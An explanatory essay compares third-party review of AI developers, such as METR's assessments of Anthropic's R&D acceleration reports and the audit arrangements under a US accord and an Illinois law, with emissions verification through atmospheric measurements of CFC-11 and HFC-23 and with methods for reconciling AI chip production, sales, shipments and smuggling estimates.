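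METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public report from August, which said that AI was making the company's research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

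The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR noticed the problem because it could read the public and private versions side by side. Reviewers are good at finding this kind of inconsistency, but nobody outside the company could have found this one without access to the private version.

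The public can't check METR's reasoning nearly as well. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. That right is valuable because it at least lets readers know that the published evidence is incomplete.

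Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it, but the company redacted nothing. They had seen only the company's internal report. When METR later got to see much more, Anthropic had much more to remove. Designers of an AI scheme should probably expect this trade-off between how much reviewers can see and how much they can publish. Emissions reviewers largely avoid it because countries publish most of their data and anyone can redo the calculation.

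A public body could review evidence that the public can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress demand the full METR report along with Anthropic's other evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent enough. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to decline an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given METR. The last point seems the most serious. METR's criticism of the February and August reports suggests that it doesn't simply approve whatever it reads, but a company with something to hide could end the arrangement or never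 start it.

### Promised audits and compulsory ones

Other arrangements for AI ask less of companies, or have yet to begin.

The mildest of these arrangements is a reporting framework run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Since 2025, developers have been able to fill in an OECD questionnaire about how they follow the code, including how they assess risks and protect their models from theft. The OECD publishes the answers. The framework resembles the Paris system, except that no expert team tests what is reported. Companies that don't take part face no penalty.

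In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised to set up internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). A committee of each company's board would evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law. He was also considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

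Trump also said that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But under the accord, each auditor's findings go to the board of the company under audit. His phrase would better describe the Paris reviews, in which experts from one country examine another's report.

Illinois will be the first state to make audits compulsory, requiring large developers there to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The maximum penalty for a first false statement is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that qualifies as a large developer, so the duty to give an auditor access may matter more than the fine.

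| Arrangement | What reviewers see | Who reviews | What the public sees | If reviewers object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris review | The report and the country's answers to questions | Experts from other countries | The report and the review | They make a recommendation |
| OECD framework | – | Nobody | The company's own answers | – |
| METR at Anthropic, late 2026 | Internal data, tools and staff | A nonprofit that the company invited | Conclusions, without most of the key evidence | They publish their criticism |
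| US accord | Evidence on whether internal controls work | An external auditor | No duty to publish reported | They tell the company's board |
| Illinois law | No audits until 2028 | An independent auditor | No audits until 2028 | The state may seek penalties for some violations |

### Whether mild review is enough

The best argument for mild review is that parties agree to it. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, while Kyoto's targets never covered more than about 40. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside their companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Four competitors would have been very unlikely to volunteer if METR could have fined them.

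Review without penalties also trains people. An expert who spends a week on another country's inventory goes home with ideas for improving their own, and a country with a weak report learns what to fix. Very few outsiders know how to examine an AI developer's records. In about a year, METR went from commenting on a draft report to spending eleven weeks studying internal data, and it probably couldn't have done the later work well without the earlier work.

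But these benefits depend on the party under review wanting to get its figures right, or at least not minding much if others find the errors. A government that had secretly broken an agreement on AI would have good reason to welcome reviewers who see only what it gives them. Their approval might leave its rivals worse off than no review would, because the rivals would stop looking for violations. A country that hides 5% of its emissions does only small, slow harm to any other country, but a hidden training run could give the country behind it an important military advantage within months. For these reasons, proposals for treaties on AI often start from nuclear inspection, which includes rights to enter sites and take samples.

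This objection seems decisive against relying on mild review alone in agreements between rival states. It is weaker when a company reports to its own government, which can compel the company to produce records and can question its staff. But the government would have to use those powers, and most of the arrangements in the table let the company decide how much its reviewers see.

The Greek case suggests a compromise in which regulators keep the review of the figures mild and attach penalties to failures that are easy to establish. A developer that kept no usable logs, or refused to let reviewers see them, might lose permission to start training runs above a certain size until it fixed the problem. Regulators would not have to prove that it had lied. Honest developers would have little to fear from this rule, so it might not drive many of them away.

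A developer with complete but false logs would still pass review. To detect the false logs, reviewers would need at least one figure that the developer hadn't supplied and couldn't alter.

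## How measurements of the air have tested reported emissions

Scientists can check reported emissions of some gases by measuring how much of each gas the air contains, estimating how much people must have released to put it there, and comparing that estimate with what countries reported. In two well-known cases, the estimate was far above the reported amount. Emissions of one gas then fell quickly, but most of the gap for the other remains.

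### From concentrations to emissions

A gas that lasts for many years spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a few remote stations are enough to measure its average concentration. Estimating the world's emissions is then a matter of bookkeeping:

Emissions = increase in the amount in the air + amount that broke down

Take HFC-23, an industrial greenhouse gas. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3*, give its average concentration in 2023 as 36.8 parts per trillion, up 0.97 from the year before. One part per trillion of the whole atmosphere is about 12,400 tonnes of this gas, and roughly 1/228 of the gas breaks down each year:

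0.97 × 12,400 + (36.8 × 12,400 ÷ 228) ≈ 12,000 + 2,000 = 14,000 tonnes

The panel used a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and got 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700. (Margins like this one are one standard deviation, so the true value should fall outside them about a third of the time.)

A world total doesn't show where the gas came from. To find out, scientists need stations close enough to the source to catch polluted air before it mixes with the rest of the atmosphere. Readings at these stations stay near a steady background level and rise whenever a plume passes. A transport model, a computer model that runs on past weather data, then calculates how much each region's emissions would add to each reading.

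Suppose a station lies downwind of regions A and B. On Monday, every thousand tonnes a year from A would raise the reading by 0.5 parts per trillion, and every thousand tonnes from B by 0.1. On Tuesday the wind has shifted, and the figures are 0.1 and 0.4. The station measures bumps of 2.2 on Monday and 1.2 on Tuesday:

0.5A + 0.1B = 2.2
0.1A + 0.4B = 1.2

Only emissions of 4,000 tonnes a year from A and 2,000 from B fit both days. This calculation is called an inversion because it works backwards from effects to causes. Real inversions use thousands of readings, and no set of emissions fits them perfectly because neither the readings nor the modeled winds are exact. The software searches for the emissions that fit best while staying reasonably close to a starting guess. Where there are few readings, the result is mostly the guess. If the guess came from the country's own inventory, agreement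 between the result and the inventory proves little, so careful teams repeat the calculation with different guesses and different models.

The method relies on four facts. Factories all release these gases into the same air, whether or not anyone declared them. Chemists know roughly how long the gases last, and nature makes little or none of them. Scientists in Ireland or Samoa can sample the air without permission from the country they are checking.

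### CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The gas destroys ozone in the upper atmosphere, so governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, to end its production by 2010. They report production under that treaty, separately from their climate reports, and from 2006 they reported almost none. Old foam and equipment still leaked the gas, but the leaks should have shrunk every year.

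In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) found that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell by 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017. Using their simplest model, they estimated that emissions rose from 54,000 tonnes a year in 2002–12 to 67,000 in 2014–16, an increase of 13,000, give or take 5,000.

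A slower fall could have causes other than someone breaking the ban, and much of the paper examines them. Changes in high-altitude winds could have slowed the gas's destruction. They did explain some of the slowdown, so the team allowed that the true rise in emissions might be as little as half its estimate. But the difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which suggests a new source in the north, and simulations with constant emissions couldn't reproduce that growth. Old foam could have leaked faster, but its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years to explain the rise. The most likely remaining explanation was unreported new production.

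The first clue to the location of the CFC-11 source came from Mauna Loa in Hawaii, where autumn winds bring air from Asia. After 2012, autumn samples with more CFC-11 also had more of two other industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. This link had not been as strong before.

Less than two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published *Blowing It* (2018), which presented evidence that 18 companies in 10 Chinese provinces were making foam with CFC-11. Executives told the group's investigators that this was common practice in the industry. According to the group, independent laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in foam samples.

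Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, then used inversions to estimate emissions from readings on two islands, one South Korean and one Japanese. The researchers explained in Dialogue Earth that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12. The increase, most of which came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, was roughly half of the global rise, and nobody has located the source of the rest.

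Rigby told Eos, a science magazine, that the signal gets more diffuse the further it travels. The stations' measurements could therefore narrow the source to a couple of provinces but not to a factory. The investigators could name companies, although they could not tell how much gas the whole industry was releasing. Together, the two kinds of evidence were much harder to dismiss than either alone.

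China stepped up inspections in 2018 and 2019. Between those two years, global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000), returning to about their 2008–12 level. Eastern China accounted for perhaps 60% (±30 percentage points) of the drop from the 2014–17 average.

Exposure in the 2018 paper and enforcement in China probably caused a large part of the fall in eastern China's CFC-11 emissions, but nobody knows how large. The region's emissions of two related chemicals began to fall a year or two before its CFC-11 emissions did, so some factories may have cut production before the paper was published. Chinese inspectors also found very little illegal production compared with what the measurements implied.

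### HFC-23

Factories that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant and a raw material for non-stick plastics, also produce HFC-23 as an unintended by-product. A tonne of HFC-23 causes as much warming over 100 years as 14,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can destroy it by burning it.

China and India, the largest producers of HCFC-22, adopted ambitious plans to destroy its by-product, HFC-23. China reported that it had cut its HFC-23 emissions by 45% in 2015, 93% in 2016 and 98% in 2017. India ordered its producers to burn the gas from October 2016.

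Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, calculated how much HFC-23 should still have been emitted. For developing countries, they multiplied HCFC-22 production by emission factors and subtracted the HFC-23 reported as destroyed. For developed countries, they used the national inventories. World emissions should have fallen by 87% between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes. They then estimated actual emissions from air measurements at stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania, which each take up to 12 readings a day. The estimate for 2017 was 12,500 tonnes higher than expected, and emissions in 2018 were the highest on record. Over three years, the excess had about the same warming effect as a year of Spain's greenhouse-gas emissions.

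The method's earlier results suggest that the large gap is not due to an error in the method. From 1995 to 2014, measured and expected emissions differed by an average of only 700 tonnes a year, according to the 2025 panel report by Montzka and colleagues. The large gap opened in 2015, just as countries began to report the big cuts.

At published rates, other known sources of HFC-23 are too small to explain the gap between reported and measured emissions. In *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment*, Adam, Western and colleagues (2024) added the HFC-23 released in making other chemicals and formed by reactions in the air. Even at the highest published rates, these sources and the reported emissions came to only 4,600 tonnes in 2021, compared with 15,500 measured. The researchers concluded that HCFC-22 factories were releasing more than countries reported,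 or that some other source was much bigger than previously thought.

The Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol took effect in China in September 2021 and has since required the country to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable" (Inside Climate News' *Is China Emitting a Climate Super Pollutant*). China reported emissions of 900 tonnes for 2023, but the panel estimated 5,600 tonnes, give or take 700, for eastern China alone.

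Global emissions in 2023 were 16% below their 2018–19 peak, and eastern China's had fallen too, but the global gap was still between 11,400 and 12,800 tonnes. The treaty's members have responded mainly by asking, at three annual meetings in a row, for reports on the gap. The treaty's technical panel scheduled its latest report for September 2026 (TEAP, 2026).

### What the air can't show

Measuring the air works worst for carbon dioxide, the gas that matters most. Plants and soils exchange more than ten times as much carbon dioxide with the air each year as fossil fuels release, so a good growing season can look like a cut in coal use. Laboratories can distinguish carbon dioxide from fossil fuels because those fuels have lost all their radioactive carbon-14, but the tests are expensive, and carbon-14 released by nuclear plants distorts the results. A country's fuel records are usually a better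 check on its fossil carbon dioxide emissions.

Another weakness is that large parts of the world have no station nearby. Regional estimates accounted for only 43% of the world's HFC-23 emissions in 2023. India reported zero emissions from its HCFC-22 factories in 2021 and 2022, and Adam and colleagues point out that nobody can check this from the air. Nobody can check Russia's reports this way either, and its reported emissions were about as large as China's. A government that wanted to cheat could use a map of the stations to judge whether it would be caught. The network also needs steady funding, and Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reported in 2025 that American support for it was at risk.

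Even near a good station, emissions estimates based on air measurements have wide margins of error. The estimate for eastern China is uncertain by about 12%, so the measurements would not detect it if a government understated the region's emissions by 10%. They revealed the error in China's reported figure because that figure was too low by a factor of at least six.

### Governments that check themselves

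Britain and Switzerland publish atmospheric estimates alongside their inventories. Neither country replaces the official figure with the measured one. When the two disagree, the compilers look for the reason, which may lie in either method.

Britain's reported emissions of HFC-134a, the gas then used in most car air conditioners, were almost twice the measured emissions in 2010. Researchers suspected that an assumption about how often garages refill the systems had caused the gap, and the inventory's compilers later revised their model. The correction was easy to accept because it lowered the country's reported emissions.

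Measurements of the air put Switzerland's methane emissions at 196,000 tonnes for 2013, give or take 18,000. This agreed with the Swiss inventory, which reported 206,000 tonnes for 2012, give or take 33,000. The result rules out a huge error in the inventory, but not one of 5 or 10%.

Self-checking doesn't guarantee accurate reports. The panel estimated that north-western Europe, including Britain, emitted about 150 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, but those countries had reported only about 20 tonnes for 2022. Australia emitted about 30 tonnes less than it reported. These amounts are tiny next to China's, but they show that reported and estimated emissions can differ by a large percentage even where nobody suspects a cover-up.

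### When a measurement changes conduct

Much the same stations, methods and scientists produced the CFC-11 and HFC-23 results, so the quality of the science can't explain why one gap closed so much faster. The circumstances were different, though:

| Question | CFC-11 | HFC-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the reporting country alter the signal? | No | No |
| Was the gap bigger than the margin of error? | Yes | Yes, by far |
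| Could scientists rule out innocent explanations? | Mostly | Partly; an unknown source is still possible |
| Did anyone know who was responsible? | Two provinces for about half the rise, and 18 companies | Eastern China for about 40% of the gap |
| Was the rule clear? | No production after 2010 | Destruction "to the extent practicable" |
| Could the government act without disowning its own claims? | Yes, by blaming illegal producers | Hardly, since it had reported the destruction itself |

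The first two conditions were enough to reveal a problem in both cases. The other four probably had more to do with whether anyone fixed it. The last condition may be the most important, because a government can crack down on rogue foam makers without much embarrassment, but if it admits that its licensed factories never destroyed the gas, it has to withdraw years of official figures. Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, but the same conditions are worth checking for any independent signal in AI, where even the first is hard to meet because there is no equivalent of the atmosphere that everyone can sample.

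Verifying claims about AI development also requires faster answers. CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, and the paper that revealed the rise appeared in 2018. The HFC-23 gap opened in 2015, and Stanley and colleagues published in 2020. A developer could start and finish dozens of training runs in five years, so a signal that took that long would be useful mainly as a historical record.

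## Reconciling declared chips with production, sales and shipments

Emissions compilers also have a much quicker check than sampling the air. They work out how much fuel a country had available to burn and compare it with the total used by its power stations, factories, vehicles and other users. Analysts can do something similar for AI chips, because somebody has to make, sell, ship and install each one.

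### Fuel supplied and fuel burned

The IPCC calls this check the reference approach. It starts with a country's apparent consumption of each fuel:

Apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − fuel for international ships and flights − increase in stocks

Suppose a country mines 100 million tonnes of coal, imports 30 million and exports 10 million, while its stockpiles grow by 5 million. That leaves 115 million tonnes to account for. If compilers add up what power stations, steelworks and other users burned and get 109 million, they still have to explain the other 6 million. In practice they compare the totals as carbon dioxide, after leaving out carbon that ends up in products such as plastics.

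The Paris rules ask countries to make this comparison and report the result. According to the IPCC's guidelines, the two totals typically differ by 5% or less. A larger gap doesn't show which total is wrong, since small users may have burned coal that nobody counted or the mines may have overstated their output. But the check takes little extra work, because energy ministries and customs offices already collect the data.

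Its main weakness is that both totals often come from the same government, which could falsify them together. Trade figures are harder to falsify because every import is another country's export, and the two countries keep separate records.

### The same balance for chips

For a country or a company, the equivalent balance is:

Chips that should be installed = chips made + chips brought in − chips sent out − chips in storage or transit − chips retired

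Suppose a government declares 200,000 installed chips. The country makes none, but it has imported 260,000 and re-exported 20,000. Another 15,000 are in warehouses and 5,000 have worn out. It should therefore have 220,000 installed, so 20,000 are unaccounted for. These chips might be in a secret data center or in a warehouse that officials forgot. If the government had declared 240,000, either it would have overstated its total or chips would have entered the country without a record.

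Chips are in some ways easier to track than coal. They come from very few factories, and they still exist after use, so an inspector can recount them. But they are far easier to smuggle, because they are worth much more for their weight. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that Malaysian authorities intercepted a shipment of servers worth $12.2 million. Coal worth that much would weigh 122,000 tonnes at $100 a tonne.

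No government or company publishes the whole balance, so analysts have to piece it together:

| Stage | Main evidence | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made | Packaging and memory capacity | Chip factories and industry analysts | Factories don't publish all the figures |
| Sold | Revenue divided by price | The seller's accounts | Prices vary and are mostly secret |
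| Shipped | Customs records | Two governments for each shipment | Broad categories, false declarations |
| Installed | Known data centers | Satellite images, permits, company statements | Many sites are missing |
| Retired | Assumed lifespans | Analysts' judgment | Few owners report it |

Retiring old chips changes total computing power relatively little. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If growth had always been that fast, chips more than three years old would make up only about 6% of all the computing power ever sold.

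### From revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, rarely says how many it has sold, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates the number from the revenue for AI computing hardware. It uses the company's comments to investors to divide that revenue among the types of chip, then divides the revenue for each type by an estimated price.

Most of the difficulty in estimating chip numbers from revenue comes from the price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue through October 2025 to the Hopper generation, mainly the H100 and H200, excluding the versions for China. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Some of the revenue comes from complete servers, which cost more per chip, and some from software. Prices also changed as shortages eased and newer models came out.

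Nvidia's chief executive has given totals that allow a test of the method, again leaving out China:

| Chips sold through October 2025 | Epoch AI's model | Nvidia's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4.3 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million |
| Both | 6.84 million | 7 million |

The totals differ by only about 2%, partly because errors cancel out. Blackwell chips are much faster, so Nvidia's figures imply about 8% more computing power than the model's. The Hopper figure is also a weak test because Epoch AI took the chief executive's statement into account when it set its price range. The Blackwell figure, about 15% too low, is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy. Rounding can't explain the shortfall. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, assumed prices that were too high, or underestimated sales of cheaper Blackwell models.

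The figures in both columns ultimately come from Nvidia. Its accounts are a better source than its claims on stage, since auditors examine the accounts and lying to investors is a crime. But a checker would still want evidence from a source other than Nvidia.

### How many chips the factories could have made

Some of that evidence comes from further up the supply chain. An advanced AI chip needs a piece of processor silicon, stacks of fast memory and a packaging process that joins them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's supply of this packaging and memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the advanced silicon.

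The supply of scarce parts limits how many chips could have been made. If known chips used 90% of the packaging, the rest could have supplied at most about 11% more chips of the same kind. Anyone who claimed that the four companies had secretly made twice as many would have to explain where the packaging and memory came from. Silicon supply doesn't give a useful limit, because there was enough for about eight times as many chips.

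The ceiling is itself uncertain because TSMC, which does the packaging, doesn't publish its capacity. Industry reports put it at between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. The estimate is also of little use for checking Huawei's chips, which rely on a separate supply chain in China.

Timing can also create a false gap. Chips enter packaging about eight weeks before their sale. If output grows 2.5-fold a year, it rises by about 15% in eight weeks, so comparing packaging with sales in the same quarter would show about 15% more chips packaged than sold. Epoch AI therefore assigns most of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter.

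Converting the value of inventory into a number of chips requires the same care, because accountants value inventory at what it cost to make, which is much less than the selling price. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, including $8.8 billion of finished products. Epoch AI assumes that 70–80% of the inventory relates to AI chips and other GPUs. If that share applies to the finished products, they would amount to about a million chips at $6,400 each, roughly what a B200 costs to make. Dividing by a selling price of $35,000 instead would give fewer than 200,000. The higher figure seems more plausible, since Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025.

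### Who owns the chips, and where they are

The next step is to divide the chips among their owners. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five biggest customers account for about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using analysts' estimates, then compares the result with what each company says it spends on buildings and equipment. For example, analysts had put Meta's share at about 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed there in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending during an AI boom. That seemed wrong, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

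Even the company's own statements can be ambiguous. "Large cloud providers" apparently excludes Meta, while "hyperscalers" includes it, so "about half" can refer to either of two groups whose shares differ by more than ten percentage points.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Most of the rest falls under "Other", where many of the owners are unknown. The breakdown doesn't list smuggled chips separately, so any that Epoch AI's sales figures include will mostly be in "Other" too.

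The last step is to find the buildings. Epoch AI searches for large AI data centers using satellite images, permits and company statements, and estimates how much computing power each one has. As of 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%.

So more than half of the capacity is probably somewhere else, and much of it may be in ordinary data centers that aren't on the list. The list mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it covers the United States better than other countries. It also misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could have a lot of computing power.

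### Ed Zitron's doubt

The technology writer Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI boom, doubts that enough data-center capacity is coming online for all the chips Nvidia has sold. This is a reasonable question, because chips can't run until there is a data center to power them. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, the 7 million chips Nvidia had sold outside China by October 2025 would need about 12 gigawatts of IT power.

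The evidence on sales and production suggests that the chips exist and that customers paid for them, but they could still be in warehouses. The 46% figure doesn't settle this either, because Epoch AI estimates the world's installed capacity from sales rather than counting it directly.

It helps to ask how long customers would have to leave chips unused. Because sales are growing so fast, recent purchases make up a large part of everything ever sold. If the computing power sold doubles every nine months, then:

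| Delay between sale and use | Share of all computing power sold that is still waiting |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 21% |
| 6 months | 37% |
| 9 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 60% |

Epoch AI assumes a delay of one quarter. If that is right, about a fifth of the capacity would be waiting at any time even when nothing was wrong, so anyone who compared total sales with running data centers would find a large gap.

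A much longer delay would be expensive. If the sites on Epoch AI's list were the only ones in use, the average delay would have to be at least ten months. Epoch AI thinks AI chips last between three and six years, so buyers would be wasting roughly 14–28% of each chip's working life. The list also leaves out older data centers that certainly exist.

So the strongest version of Zitron's doubt, that most of the chips are idle, looks unlikely, but a milder version could well be true. If problems with power and construction had stretched the average delay to six months, more than a third of the capacity would be waiting to be used, and an estimate of 30–79% is too uncertain to detect this.

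Some large stocks of unused chips do exist. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter mainland China. But that is less than 3% of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, so it would take many stocks of this size to support the doubt.

### Chips that go missing

The balance reveals more when it covers a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for.

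The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the chips went to China. Some may have been in transit, in storage, or at sites that Nvidia didn't catalogue. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing capacity but only about 3% of the world's. Checkers could not notice a 3% error in the worldwide balance, where the count of Blackwell chips alone may be off by 15%. They can therefore learn much more about smuggling from the balance for a country, a company or a single shipment.

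### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

The estimate combines two approaches, one based on chips that leave legal supply chains and one based on chips for sale in China.

Epoch AI collected a dozen cases of alleged chip diversion from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Almost 90% of this comes from two cases, Megaspeed and the US Justice Department's accusation that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI then reduced the total because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may not have reached China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly says that servers worth $510 million arrived there, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did.

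Finally, Epoch AI has to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. It divides the amount detected by the share of smuggling that it thinks gets detected. Suppose that 150,000 H100e from the known cases really reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 188,000 |

Epoch AI uses a range of 10–80% for the detection rate, with a median of 25% (one of its notes gives the range as 10–60%). The estimate varies by a factor of eight across the wider range, but by a factor of only about 1.5 across the range for how much of the reporting is accurate, 61–94%. A court verdict on every known case would therefore barely narrow the estimate, just as a perfect cattle census would barely narrow a country's estimate of methane from cows if it didn't know how much each cow emits.

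The detection rate is also the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI bases it partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illegal trades because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments. That seems right, but the estimate still relies on an analogy with other crimes. Two cases make up most of the known total, so one undiscovered scheme as big as Supermicro's would outweigh all the small cases combined.

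C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked at six months of government records and counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents and trade data. It concluded that its findings almost certainly understated the true volume.

The second approach uses resale evidence, multiplying the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates that there were between 38 and 150 vendors, and generally puts a vendor's sales between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Typical values are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips per vendor, which gives 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors, which implies a total of roughly 146,000 smuggled chips. Its full model, which also draws on the diversion evidence, gives 169,000 for that year.

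This approach doesn't need a detection rate for smuggling, but it does need a similar unknown, the sales per vendor. The top of the range for that figure is nearly 60 times the bottom. Reporters can count online shops fairly easily, but they rarely see a shop's accounts.

| Approach | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
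| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The bottom of the combined range is higher than the bottom of either separate range because Epoch AI averages random draws from the two estimates, and a very low draw from one is usually averaged with a higher one from the other. The narrower range is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are mostly independent. Some of the same cases and press investigations appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

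Other estimates are similar. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its method, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be.

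### Two records of the same trade

Customs data can point to smuggling even when no smuggler is caught. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz says the difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips (*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

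Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of American AI chips since 2025, so a smuggler has a reason to lie to Malaysian customs. Selling such chips isn't illegal in China, so the smuggler has much less reason to lie on arrival there. The servers that Malaysia intercepted fit this pattern, because someone had falsely declared them as electric components.

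There are several innocent explanations, though:

- **Indirect routes.** Customs offices usually record where imports were made, but they record exports by destination. If a company sends Malaysian-made servers to a warehouse in Singapore and later sells them to China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Malaysia does make a lot of servers. TrendForce (2025) relays a report that Supermicro's new capacity in Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month.
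- **Different categories.** One customs office may record a shipment as servers and the other as computer parts. Nor do the categories isolate AI equipment. Tom's Hardware's *massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to malaysia* points out that the codes can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops.
- **Freight and timing.** Import values usually include shipping and insurance, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. These effects are real but far too small to turn $0.6 billion into $3.8 billion.

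Indirect trade seems the most serious of these. An analyst could test it by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong were large enough to account for the gap. The analyst could also compare Chinese and Malaysian records for ordinary computers, which nobody needs to smuggle. If those records disagreed just as badly, the server gap would be much less suspicious.

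If the whole $3.2 billion was AI servers, it would have bought 91,000 H100e at about $35,000 per chip for H100 servers, or 71,000 chips (180,000 H100e) at about $45,000 per chip for GB200 servers. Both amounts are smaller than Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. The customs gap therefore supports the view that smuggling is substantial, but it doesn't show whether the total is 300,000 or 1.6 million.

Customs records are more useful for showing how chips are distributed among countries. Epoch AI combines them with data on domestic production and estimates that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself.

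### Making the remainder smaller

Analysts could narrow these gaps a little with better price data, but finding missing chips would require tracking each chip individually.

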